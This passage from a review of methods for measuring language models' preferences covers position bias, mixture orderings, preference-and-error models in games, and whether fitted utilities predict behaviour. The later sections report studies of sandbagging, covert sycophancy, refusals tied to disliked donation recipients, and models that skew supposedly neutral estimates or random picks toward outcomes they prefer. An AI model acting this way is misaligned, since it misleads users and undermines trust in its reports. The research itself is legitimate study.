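Here $x_f^A$ and $x_f^B$ are the two drugs' levels on attribute f, coded as −1, 0 or 1, and $\beta_f$ is the attribute's weight. The driver of a choice is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice. Across questions about drugs, policies and software, and four model families with and without reasoning, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute the model named was the fitted driver only 61% of the time.

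Part of this gap comes from how the driver is defined. Freedman and Toni base it on the choice that the weights predict, not the one the model makes. When the prediction is wrong, which happens about a fifth of the time, the driver supports the option that the model rejected, so the model is unlikely to name it. If none of the matches came from those cases, the match rate among correctly predicted choices would be about 76%. Guesses would also match the driver fairly often, since often only one or two attributes favour the chosen option.

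The models' answers did carry some information, however. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, models named symmetry 0.3% of the time, and it was the fitted driver in under 2% of cases. With reasoning switched on, the match between named and fitted attributes improved in all three subjects for GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen3-14B. The match got worse for Ministral 3 14B, but its choices also became harder to predict.

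When the attribute a model names differs from the fitted driver, the weights predict the model's next choice better, because Freedman and Toni fitted them to predict choices. They may not explain its reasons better. The equation gives safety the same weight in every problem, so it would misdescribe a model that cares about safety only when safety is low. Such a model might name the correct attribute even when the fitted driver is a different one.

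### The missing test

No published experiment seems to have asked a language model both to choose between a safer bet and a long shot and to state a price for each. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) comes close. It offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 in exchange for inconveniences to the user, such as a long walk or pain, and defined the price of an inconvenience as the sum at which a model accepts half the time. Mixtral turned down €1,000 for a ten-kilometre walk. But these prices come from decisions to accept or decline, and a model asked to name its own price might give a very different figure.

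The full test would take few resources. A researcher would ask each question in a new conversation, so that the model couldn't match its price to an earlier choice, and would present every pair of bets in both orders. The model would value each bet by naming a sum, by using a list of sure sums, and by giving an equivalent chance of winning a fixed prize. The researcher would also offer choices between each bet and a sure sum, to check for circular preferences.

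Language models suit this test better than people do because a researcher can ask the same model the same question hundreds of times. The rule about opposite sides of one half then applies to a single model, without assumptions about how preferences vary in a population. Suppose that, over a few hundred answers to each question, a model chose the safer bet 70% of the time but priced the long shot higher 70% of the time. Symmetric noise around one stable preference could not explain that. If the model instead priced the safer bet higher 55% of the time, noise might be enough to explain the results.

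Bets on money may be too easy, because a model that reasons can work out that both bets are worth $4.47 and price them the same. It may also recognise the experiment from its training data. Unfamiliar bets on outcomes with no obvious price, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, would be harder to price by arithmetic. The researcher could also test the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues derived from forced choices, by asking GPT-4o how many American patients saved would be as good as ten Japanese patients saved. An answer near 100 would match their rate of ten to one, while an answer near ten would mean that their rate depends on using forced choices and fitted curves instead of asking for a number directly.

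## Models that estimate preferences and errors together

A utility function over outcomes can't explain why a language model answers "A" even after the options are swapped, or why its choices form a cycle. A researcher whose function fits badly can add a term for position, let losses count for more than equal gains, or suppose that the model switches between two rankings. With each addition, the function will fit her data at least as well as before, even if nothing in the model corresponds to the addition, so she needs a reason besides fit to believe in it.

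### When an extra term is worth adding

Suppose a researcher asks about every pair of ten options in both orders and records the log-odds of "A" each time, for 90 log-odds in total. Fitting a utility for each option takes nine parameters, because only the differences between utilities matter. Adding one position bias shared by all pairs makes ten parameters, which leaves 80 restrictions that the answers could violate. Using a separate position bias for each pair instead makes 54 parameters and leaves 36 restrictions. If the bias can also differ between the two orders of a pair, she can match any set of 90 log-odds exactly, so she learns nothing from the match.

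Counting parameters isn't enough, though. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, point out that a single number can encode any behaviour if the rule for turning it into answers is flexible enough. For example, the single parameter 0.1101 could record that a model answered "A", "A", "B" and "A" to four questions, but it wouldn't help predict the answer to a fifth.

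A better check is to predict choices that were not used in the fitting. If the researcher holds back random pairs, a term that captures a quirk of one wording will pass, because the held-back questions have the same wording. Holding back a whole wording or task is a harder test. She should also choose the terms before she sees the choices. If she tries 20 useless terms, and each has an independent 5% chance of seeming to help, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

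A researcher can also test her method on a chooser whose preferences she already knows. If the method can't recover those preferences, she has no reason to trust its results for a language model.

An extended function could pass all these checks without showing which of its terms are preferences. This is again Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of the unknown planner. Good predictions can show that position and outcome both affect the choice, but we need a further assumption to call one an error and the other a preference.

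### Several orderings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model's inconsistent choices come from several rankings, each internally consistent. They tested seven open models, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B, on four sets of 50 items. The models had to choose the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier of two jokes, and which of two pedestrians a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last set comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that put such dilemmas to the public. Each model compared every pair under four prompts and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

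They first tested whether a single ranking with noise could explain the answers. They measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that a model that usually picks x over y and y over z pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. They then compared the average shortfall with that of simulated choices, which depended only on the gap between two items' overall win rates. The real shortfall was larger in nearly all cases.

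Chawla and colleagues' test assumes that the noise is the same for every item, so it doesn't support their conclusion that no single ordering explains the answers, whatever the noise. A Thurstonian model in which each outcome has its own variance, like the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted, can violate strong transitivity even with a single ranking of average utilities. Circular choices are harder to attribute to noise. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If sampling error didn't produce that circle, no Thurstonian model fits it.

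The violations remained when each prompt and order was analyzed separately, with an average excess between 0.02 and 9 percentage points. But fixing the order doesn't remove position bias. Suppose x, y and z have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and being listed first adds 1. If x always comes before y, and z always comes before both, the model picks x over y 88% of the time but x over z only 73%. These choices violate strong transitivity even though the model has one ranking and a constant bias. The main test pools both orders, which controls for a constant bias, but it also pools the four prompts. Averaging the orders within each prompt would control for both a constant bias and differences between prompts.

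Their alternative is a mixture. For each answer, the model draws one of up to five orderings at random and then chooses noisily according to it:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_{xk}-u_{yk})}}\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the chance of drawing ordering k, $u_{xk}$ is the utility of x in that ordering, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the model picks between the two options at random, with equal probability.

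Because the chances $\pi_k$ are the same for every question, the mixture is a random utility model and can't fit every pattern of choices. It could not have fit most of the answer sets in Wasson and colleagues' study of moral principles.

The mixture is still a flexible model. To explain 1,225 pairs of 50 items, a single ordering takes 49 numbers, and five orderings with their coin tosses and weights take 254. Chawla and colleagues use a prior that favours a small number of orderings, and they report the effective number of orderings, which is 2 for two equally likely orderings and about 1.4 for a 90–10 split. The effective number was close to 1 in nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, and it reached 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the Moral Machine. That is so close to the limit of five that it suggests the fit might have included more orderings if the limit were higher. It might also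 mean that a mixture is the wrong kind of model for those answers.

To check whether the extra numbers improved prediction, they held back all the answers for one fifth of the pairs at a time. They compared the mixture with one ordering, and also with one ordering plus the coin toss, to rule out the coin toss as the source of the whole improvement. The mixture usually predicted the held-back answers at least as well as either alternative. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

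On jokes, however, the fitted mixture had more than one ordering for five of the seven models. The effective number of orderings is therefore weak evidence by itself, since extra orderings can appear in the fit without improving predictions much. The comparison also left out a natural alternative, the Thurstonian model with a variance for each item, which has 98 numbers to adjust. If that model predicted the held-back pairs as well as the mixture does, there would be little reason to believe in several orderings, except where the choices clearly form circles.

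The method did well on simulated choices from known mixtures. It recovered the utilities almost perfectly when there was one ordering, and with a correlation of 0.95 when there were five. It failed when coin tosses dominated, or when there were many very similar orderings. But all the simulated choosers were mixtures. Simulating a chooser with one ordering and unequal noise would show whether the method finds extra orderings that don't exist.

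### What an ordering might be

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", meaning only that it behaves as if it had several preference orderings. Language models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from the ratings of many annotators, so they might carry several points of view.

The mixture found three orderings in the human answers to the Moral Machine. The largest, with 59% of the weight, spares children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, spares doctors, executives and people crossing legally. These two could easily belong to different groups of people. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which correlated at 0.68 with the largest human one. Gemma 3 12B had about two, which are harder to interpret. One spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller.

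The factual tasks show that an ordering need not represent a point of view. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it third in two orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues interpret several orderings as confusion when the question is factual and as a plurality of values when it is moral. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on the subject of the question. The same equation fits both kinds of answers, and a model could be just as confused about a moral question as about a factual one.

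An ordering might also depend on the prompt. The mixture pools choices from all four prompts, two of which gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. If one ordering applied mainly to the comedian prompts, we would have a rule for when the model uses it, and we would learn something about role-play from the fit.

The data can't show whether a model keeps the same ordering from one answer to the next, because each answer comes from a separate conversation with its own random draw. A better test could use Smolin and Wilder's method. They let a model reason about a case, copied each piece of reasoning into several new conversations, and asked for a probability in each. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in answers to a given case. A researcher could similarly let a model reason about self-driving cars in general, then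 ask about a different pair of pedestrians in each copy. If reasoning that leads the model to spare the child in one copy also tends to lead it to spare the pregnant woman in another, and the same holds for the doctor and the executive, the orderings describe more than average choices.

### Preferences and mistakes in games

A second ordering doesn't show whether a surprising choice is a mistake. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to determine this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* by estimating preferences and errors together. They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games against a scripted partner, and explained the partner's rule in the prompt. Games lasted one to five rounds. In each round, the model got ten tokens and decided how many to put into a public good, a fund to avert a collective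 loss, or extracting a shared resource, depending on the game. Its choices also affected an environmental score.

The utility function has four preference parameters:

$$U = \frac{1}{10}\left\{m\,[(1-a)X + aY] - q\,|X-Y| + e\,E\right\}$$

X is the model's own earnings, Y its partner's and E the environmental score. The weights m, q and e cover money, inequality and the environment, and a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. A negative q means that the model likes inequality. Five further parameters describe how its choices can depart from maximising U:

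| Parameter | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Discounting | Giving less weight to later rounds |
| One-step planning | Ignoring later rounds in some decisions |
| Precision | Choosing worse actions at times, mostly when they are nearly as good |
| Repetition bias | Tending to repeat or avoid the previous action |
| Lapses | Choosing at random in some decisions |

Suppose each token a model puts into the public good returns 0.6 tokens to it and 0.9 to its partner. Ignoring inequality and the environment, contributing raises the model's utility only if a is above 0.31. A model that contributes nothing may care little about its partner or may have made a mistake, and we can't tell which from one such decision. But if it starts contributing when the partner's return rises, its choices aren't random, and we can roughly estimate a from the return at which it starts. We can also vary the number of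 rounds. If a model depletes the shared resource only when there are later rounds to save it for, poor planning is a likely explanation.

Some ambiguities remain however many games the model plays. For example, doubling m, q and e while halving the precision leaves every choice probability the same. Abels and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring m, e and the size of q to add up to one, which only sets the scale and doesn't change any prediction.

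The method separates preference from error by assuming that the two lists are correct. Suppose a model contributes nothing to public goods out of habit, having learned from game theory textbooks that players do this. None of the five error parameters describes such a habit, so the method would probably estimate that the model has little concern for its partner. If a model liked being consistent for its own sake, the method would count this preference as repetition bias, which is one of the errors. The method also requires that precision not be negative, which excludes a model that reliably does what it least wants.

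Before seeing any choices, Abels and colleagues expect lapses in about 20% of decisions and one-step planning in about 20% of the rest. Their priors also favour high precision. Other things being equal, the method therefore tends to explain a choice by the model's preferences rather than by mistakes. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and errors together doesn't establish a unique way to separate them.

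### Holding one part fixed

To test whether both parts were needed, Abels and colleagues instructed the language models to follow 23 profiles with known weights, such as one that put all the weight on the environment. They then compared predictions for game scenarios left out of the fitting. When they fixed the preferences at the instructed weights and fitted only the five error parameters, the predictions were worse than the full model's on every measure in all three games. The improvement therefore didn't come from the error parameters alone. The language models' choices departed from the instructed weights in a way that carried over to new scenarios.

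Fitting the preferences while allowing almost no errors also gave worse predictions. This comparison is less informative, because a model that allows almost no errors gives a tiny probability to any choice it doesn't predict, so it scores very badly on at least one of the measures. None of the four comparisons includes the usual softmax model, which has freely fitted preferences and precision as the only other parameter, so they don't show whether discounting, one-step planning, repetition and lapses improve the predictions enough to justify four more parameters.

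The instructed profiles also provide known preferences for testing the method, which recovered the extreme ones fairly well. Profiles with no concern for the partner got an average a of 0.05 in the games, and those concerned only with the partner got 0.93. The method barely distinguished intermediate profiles, estimating money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 as 0.47 and 0.48. The profile that cared only about the environment got an environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about averting a loss but 0.42 in the game about the shared resource. The model may not have followed the instruction there, or the method may have misread its choices. The test can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers know which preferences they told the model to adopt, but not whether it adopted them.

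### Economic tests and strategic play

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 economic tests, ten of them established, such as dividing money with a stranger or paying to retire carbon permits. They fitted the same utility function to the answers, modelling errors only through precision and lapses. With no profile in the prompt, all three models weighted the other person's money about as heavily as their own in the tests, but gave the partner's money a weight close to zero in the games. The environmental weights were also lower in the games.

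Poor planning can't be the whole reason, because even in the last round of a game, when there is nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the tests predicted. The models may have different preferences when they play, or the word "game" may trigger a habit of playing to win. The equations would treat either as a difference in preferences. Each game had only one description, so rewriting the public goods game as a decision about a shared garden would be a simple way to start separating the two explanations.

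Estimates from different games agreed better with each other than with the test results, particularly on the weights for money and the environment. Parameters fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming perfect play with the instructed preferences. But Abels and colleagues carried over the error parameters along with the preferences. If a model lapses or repeats itself in every game, the error parameters alone could improve the predictions. Carrying over only the preferences and refitting the errors in the new game would show how much the preferences contribute.

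### Planting a preference

Training can install a preference more directly than an instruction can. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on their own examples to choose portfolios according to their utility formula for return and risk. They set β, the dislike of risk, to 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in another. The model's default before fine-tuning was 0.0091. Given a choice between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 40%, the first version should take the riskier portfolio and the second the safer one, because the preferred portfolio changes at a β of about 0.0026.

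For each training menu, they calculated the difference in utility between the two portfolios and trained the model to give the corresponding log-odds. They then estimated β from menus outside the training set, using the log-odds correction for position. They report that the trained models' choices matched the targets with high precision.

This is good evidence that the estimator works when there is a preference to find. It could have failed if, for example, the menus hadn't varied return and risk independently enough, or the correction had left some position bias in the estimate. The training also carried over to new combinations of return and risk, so the model hadn't just memorised its examples.

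It doesn't show that the default of 0.0091 is a preference. In the trained models, differences in log-odds follow the formula because Buchanan and Foster trained the models that way. For the untrained model, they assume that the formula holds, and the estimator returns a β whether or not it does. Perhaps investment writing tends to pair high standard deviations with warnings, and the model has learned to avoid the larger number regardless of what it means for the investor. If so, its choices would still give a positive β, and the formula might fit them well.

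The default's estimate also fell to 0.00015 when the question was rewritten as a compact list. A researcher could test the trained models with the same change of wording. If the estimate for the model trained to 0.0045 stayed near that value, the estimator could evidently find a stable attitude to risk in a model that has one, and the instability would come from the default model. If the estimate moved as much as the default's did, the training would have taught the model a way of answering one kind of question. The researcher could also train a model to follow a rule unrelated to returns or risk, such as picking the portfolio with the longer description, and check that the fit is poor.

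### One number across several framings

Smolin and Wilder come closest to testing prediction across wordings, though they estimate beliefs rather than preferences. They gave 500 cases in each of three subjects to nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will give the higher result. Each model answered 16 questions per case, giving a probability for some and a decision for others, such as whether to test the patient.

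They assume that all 16 answers to a case depend on one number z, the language model's degree of belief. To prevent z from encoding arbitrary behaviour, they require that a higher z always makes a "yes" more likely, and they tie its scale to the probability the language model states. Adding a second number per case or allowing more complicated curves gave no detectable improvement, which is a good reason to keep the simpler model.

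Many of the decisions came in three framings that should lead to the same choice. For example, the prompt might tell the model to act if the probability is above 33%, say that missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm, or offer a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. All three make acting worthwhile above a probability of one third. Smolin and Wilder describe them with a single equation:

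$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{P(\text{not act})} = \alpha + \beta\left[\ln\frac{z}{1-z} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right]$$

Here t is the threshold that the instructions imply, and α and β (unrelated to the attitude to risk above) are the same for every framing. They could therefore fit the equation to two framings and predict decisions in the third, or do the same with subjects. For the most capable models, these predictions explained roughly 60–80% of the variation in decisions. Some of that may come from the thresholds, since a model told to act at 5% will act more often than one told to act at 33%, regardless of its probability estimates.

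Weaker models did much worse at this. Their thresholds shifted with the framing, and they often required more certainty to act when the question was a bet. Their answers still rose and fell with z, so a separate threshold for each framing described them better than a single one. Choosing those thresholds after seeing the decisions in the new framing would be ad hoc. A researcher can avoid that by estimating the betting threshold from bets on kidney patients and using it to predict bets on werewolves.

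The prompts supplied the payoffs in most of these decisions, so the study mainly tests how models turn beliefs into choices when told what each outcome is worth. Beliefs are also easier to test than utilities in one respect, because a model can state a belief as a probability, while there is no such natural scale for how much it would like something. For the best models, the stated probability alone did over 90% as well as all the other answers together.

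The design would still work for utilities. A researcher could estimate one number per outcome from forced choices and ratings, hold fixed the equation that links those numbers to decisions, and predict which outcomes the model would accept in a trade it had never seen. If those numbers predicted the trades, the model's answers would have a common source. That source could still be how pleasant the descriptions sound, so the researcher would also have to vary the wording.

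## Whether fitted utilities predict behaviour elsewhere

A utility function that predicts only more answers to the questions it was fitted on is a summary of those answers. Calling it a preference suggests that it also predicts other behaviour. If someone prefers one charity to another, we expect her to give the preferred charity more money, recommend it to friends and perhaps work harder when it stands to gain. Researchers have checked how well short economic tests predict people's behaviour in strategic games. Abels and colleagues point out that nobody had validated the same link for language models, and it did not hold in the games described in the previous section.

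### From a letter to an open answer

Mazeika and colleagues took a first step beyond forced choices. They asked models open-ended questions and counted how often the answers named the option with the highest fitted utility. This rate rose with model size and passed 60% for the largest models.

How far that beats chance depends on the number of plausible answers. A model picking at random from ten options would name the best one 10% of the time. The measure is also strict, because naming the second-best option counts as a miss even if the two are nearly tied.

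But the task differs from the original one only in format. The model still gives an opinion about imaginary outcomes, and its answer has no consequences. If asked which painting to save from a burning museum, a model that chooses by fame would name the Mona Lisa, and it would also have picked the Mona Lisa from every pair. The two kinds of answer would agree perfectly, but we still wouldn't know whether the model cares what happens to the painting.

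### Offering preferred outcomes as prizes

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, tests behaviour much further from the original questions. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, first made forced choices in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals, and adopting political policies. The utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

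The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's work was judged the best. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces in both orders, without seeing the promises.

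To check whether the panel could detect better work at all, Zhou and Ackerman also ran the same competition with other differences between the two prompts, such as adding a line urging the model to try as hard as possible. The table gives the first prompt's share of wins in each row, excluding ties.

| Prompts compared | Share won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
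| Exhortation, no exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |
| Preferred outcome, help for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4 |

The exhortation reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a preferred outcome did so in none. Yet the two outcomes in a comparison differed by 2.18 in fitted utility on average. If each outcome's utility has a variance of 1, a model forced to choose between outcomes that far apart would pick the preferred one about 94% of the time.

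A small effect could still exist. The upper end of the interval around the 51.2% share is, in log-odds, about an eighth of the effect of exhortation. The panel also declared 4,535 of the 8,400 comparisons ties, and counting each tie as half a win for each side would bring the share even closer to 50%.

Larger gaps in utility did not reliably produce more wins, although the tenth of the comparisons with the largest gaps had the highest share of wins, 57.3%. If the comparisons were independent, at least one of ten such groups would reach a share that high by chance only about 2% of the time. A larger experiment with extreme outcomes would therefore be worth running.

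### Why a preference might not improve an essay

The models may already have been doing their best under the ordinary prompt. The exhortation improved the work, but it may have done so by changing how the models interpreted the request. It made the incident reports 66 words longer on average and the essays 17 words longer, and the panel tended to favour longer pieces. A model told to produce its strongest possible essay may take this as a request for a more elaborate one, so it could already have been writing the best ordinary essay it could.

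Or the models may not have believed the strange promise that a sponsor would save 60 people from terminal illness if an unrelated essay won a competition. Their work did get worse when the same kind of promise involved a harmful outcome, so they weren't ignoring that part of the prompt. But they could have reacted to the harmful text without believing that anyone would fund the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, and just reading about one might make a model more guarded. They removed outright refusals before judging the work, but guarded essays that weren't refusals would have remained.

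The choice of prizes also matters. Suppose a model picks a level of effort e to maximise

$$p(e)\,U_{\text{prize}} + [1-p(e)]\,U_{\text{no prize}} - c(e)$$

where p(e) is its chance of winning and c(e) is what the effort costs it, if anything. The reward for extra effort is the rise in p(e) times the difference between the two utilities. If effort costs the model nothing, it should do its best for any prize that is better than no prize, and a thousand lives would inspire no better an essay than one. In three of the four areas, even the dispreferred outcome was a life saved. The same reasoning predicts worse work for harmful prizes, which is what happened.

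Political policies are a harder test for this explanation. The lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide ban on abortion, which the models may well rank below no outcome at all. Yet wins did not rise reliably with the gap in utility in any area. Essays written for preferred outcomes also did no better than essays written with no outcome attached. This suggests that the request for an essay determines how well the model writes, whatever outcome is attached.

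People sometimes behave this way too. A professional translator may hope that one client's campaign succeeds and another's fails, yet translate equally well for both. She still prefers one campaign, and might reveal this if asked which to support. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the elicited preferences don't motivate models as equivalent preferences would motivate an animal, and so aren't necessarily a safety concern even when they look misaligned. Their results support this for writing quality, but leave open whether a model's preferences affect what it recommends.

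### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, directly tested whether models' preferences predict their recommendations. They gave five unnamed frontier models pairs drawn from 72 possible recipients of donations and asked which the model preferred. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The rankings from the two questions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the models' answers correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91.

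These links are very strong, but the first connects two similar questions. Slama and colleagues also asked each model to rank 36 recipients in a single answer, and those rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with the rankings from pairwise preferences. The pairwise preferences therefore agreed slightly better with answers to the donation question than with the single-answer rankings. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" may be nearly the same question for a model that judges both by how worthy a recipient sounds. The prompt also included a statement that the user understood the decision was subjective, which may have led the model to use its own opinion.

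But the similarity makes little difference to a user. Someone who asks for advice gets the model's ranking whether or not she wanted it, and may not know that the model has one.

Refusing to choose is less like answering the original question. Slama and colleagues normally used a prompt that made the model begin its answer by agreeing to help. Without this, models often declined to choose, and the researchers counted how many attempts it took to get an answer, up to 100. All five models refused more often when the pair included recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons, describing the donation as a personal decision in 96–99% of refusals involving their most-preferred recipients and 51–61% of those involving their least-preferred.

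The models' preferences may not cause the refusals. If some recipients are politically controversial, training could have taught models both to rank them low and to avoid discussing them. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational. One could check whether each model's own ranking predicts its refusals better than the other four models' rankings do. If it doesn't, the refusals probably depend on something about the recipients that all the models respond to.

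The third kind of behaviour was performance on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Before asking the questions, the user said that correct answers in a competition would earn a donation for a named recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 between preference and accuracy. One model tended to do worse for recipients it preferred, and two showed no significant relationship.

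The effect is smaller than the correlations suggest. In the model with the correlation of 0.64, accuracy ranged from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred. With 9,427 questions per recipient, even differences this small can put the recipients in a fairly consistent order. Before the experiment, Slama and colleagues decided to count an effect in two models as weak evidence of a general pattern.

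They also tried longer tasks in which the model used tools, with 53 from GAIA (a test of general assistance) and 16 from Cybench (a set of hacking challenges). Performance did not differ significantly between each model's five favourite recipients and its five least favourite. With five attempts per task and recipient, each side had 1,325 attempts at GAIA and 400 at Cybench. If the attempts were independent and about half succeeded, a difference would have to reach roughly 4 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on Cybench to be significant. The experiment could therefore have detected a large drop in performance for the least favourite recipients, but it would have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

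These experiments relate to *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, though Slama and colleagues note that they did not measure it directly. They kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which left little opportunity to plan a poor performance. A model that reasons at length might behave differently.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Some researchers object to hypothetical choices altogether. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models choose between two tasks, state their choice on the first line of their answer, and then carry out the chosen task. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

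In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones that needed about the same amount of text. This difference was larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between the difference and a general measure of capability was 0.83.

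Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but it could also be error avoidance, because their tedious tasks all have correct answers and their creative tasks don't. A model that chose tasks to avoid mistakes would also choose converting 80 numbers over converting 160, and would have less reason to avoid writing extra metaphors. A tedious task that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying the same word repeatedly, would help distinguish the two explanations.

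In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, and the researchers labelled them by type. They also asked models to write about any topic they chose, then had a language model write questions that would prompt similar texts. Nearly every model favoured these "leisure" questions, usually followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. Ethical judgements and product recommendations came near the bottom for all twenty models. The gap between the top and bottom types was usually large enough for a model to pick the top type 97% of the time.

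What a model writes freely predicts which leisure questions it will choose, which suggests transfer. But the preference may partly be for style, because a language model wrote all the leisure questions while people wrote those in the other categories, and Wang and colleagues separately found that models prefer well-written questions. Adding model-written questions about product recommendations to the comparison would show how much of the preference is for style.

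Wang and colleagues also had models label questions by how unwelcome an honest answer would be to the person asking. Models picked questions with the most unwelcome answers over otherwise similar ones only about 14% of the time. They call this covert sycophancy, since the model avoids disappointing the user by answering someone else instead.

The third experiment used professional tasks from a test called GDPval. Models tended to favour scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. The researchers cut the work off after 300 tokens to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose. Models' rankings agreed less than they did for types of question, with typical correlations of 0.5–0.6 compared with 0.79.

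Requiring a model to do the task it chooses answers the complaint that its choice has no consequences. The choices show a stable disposition to pick some tasks over others, which is all that Wang and colleagues mean by a preference. But they fitted their utilities to these same choices and didn't test whether answers to hypothetical questions would have predicted them. They could test this by asking each model which task it would rather do, without making it do either, and comparing the resulting ranking with the one from its actual choices. Also, having to do the task is a consequence for the model only if it matters to the model which task it does.

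Position bias remained a problem even when the choices involved real work. More capable models made fewer circular choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. The correlation was −0.60 after excluding models with a strong position bias. For professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues reply that circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. The choices are incoherent, but a position bias is not evidence of how the model ranks the tasks.

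### When the user asks for no preference

A model that gives its opinion when asked for advice is arguably doing its job. It is more surprising if its preferences affect an answer that is supposed to be neutral. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases.

Researchers asked models for their most accurate estimate of, for example, the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user in the prompt added that he had a bet with a friend. The two of them would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. A second version of the prompt swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when the prompt didn't mention a bet, so a model that ignored the bet would give an estimate that sent the donation to the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did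 so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58% of the time.

An outcome described in a prompt can therefore change what a model does, which makes the failure of prizes to improve essays more informative. The bet differs from the competition in that the model can secure the good outcome just by giving a different number, whereas better writing only raises the chance of winning. The bet also sets a good outcome against a bad one, while the competition mostly offered outcomes that were all good.

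However, the bet is a weak test of fitted utilities, because anyone could predict without a utility function that a model will favour "a good cause" over "a bad cause". The bias may also have more to do with the user than with charity, since it was at or near its strongest when the only stake was whether the user and his friend had to run 200 metres naked.

In other experiments, the researchers inferred the preference from the behaviour it was meant to explain. In one, a user considering a job offer asked Claude Fable 5 for relevant research. The model cited a paper on making dull jobs more interesting in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. This is good evidence that the company's name influenced the answer. But if bias of this kind is our only evidence that the model favours Anthropic, we haven't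 used that preference to predict anything.

Betley and colleagues did measure preferences first, by asking models to rate 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles from 0 to 100. In new conversations, they posed as a group of friends who couldn't agree and asked the model to choose between two of the activities completely at random. GPT-5.5 more often picked activities it had rated highly, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often it was picked.

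The researchers then gave the model a tool that reported the time to a millionth of a second, which it could have used to make a fair choice. The correlation fell only to 0.53. GPT-5.5 often checked the time before deciding what the digits would mean. With a tool that tossed a coin, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation fell to 0.14. Two of the Claude models showed no bias at their highest reasoning settings.

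In this case the ratings predicted behaviour that the user had asked the model to avoid, so the model wasn't just answering the rating question again. The ratings might still measure what the model thinks would be good for the friends rather than what it likes. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of the users' welfare and found that the preference ratings usually explained the choices better. But the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out this possibility.

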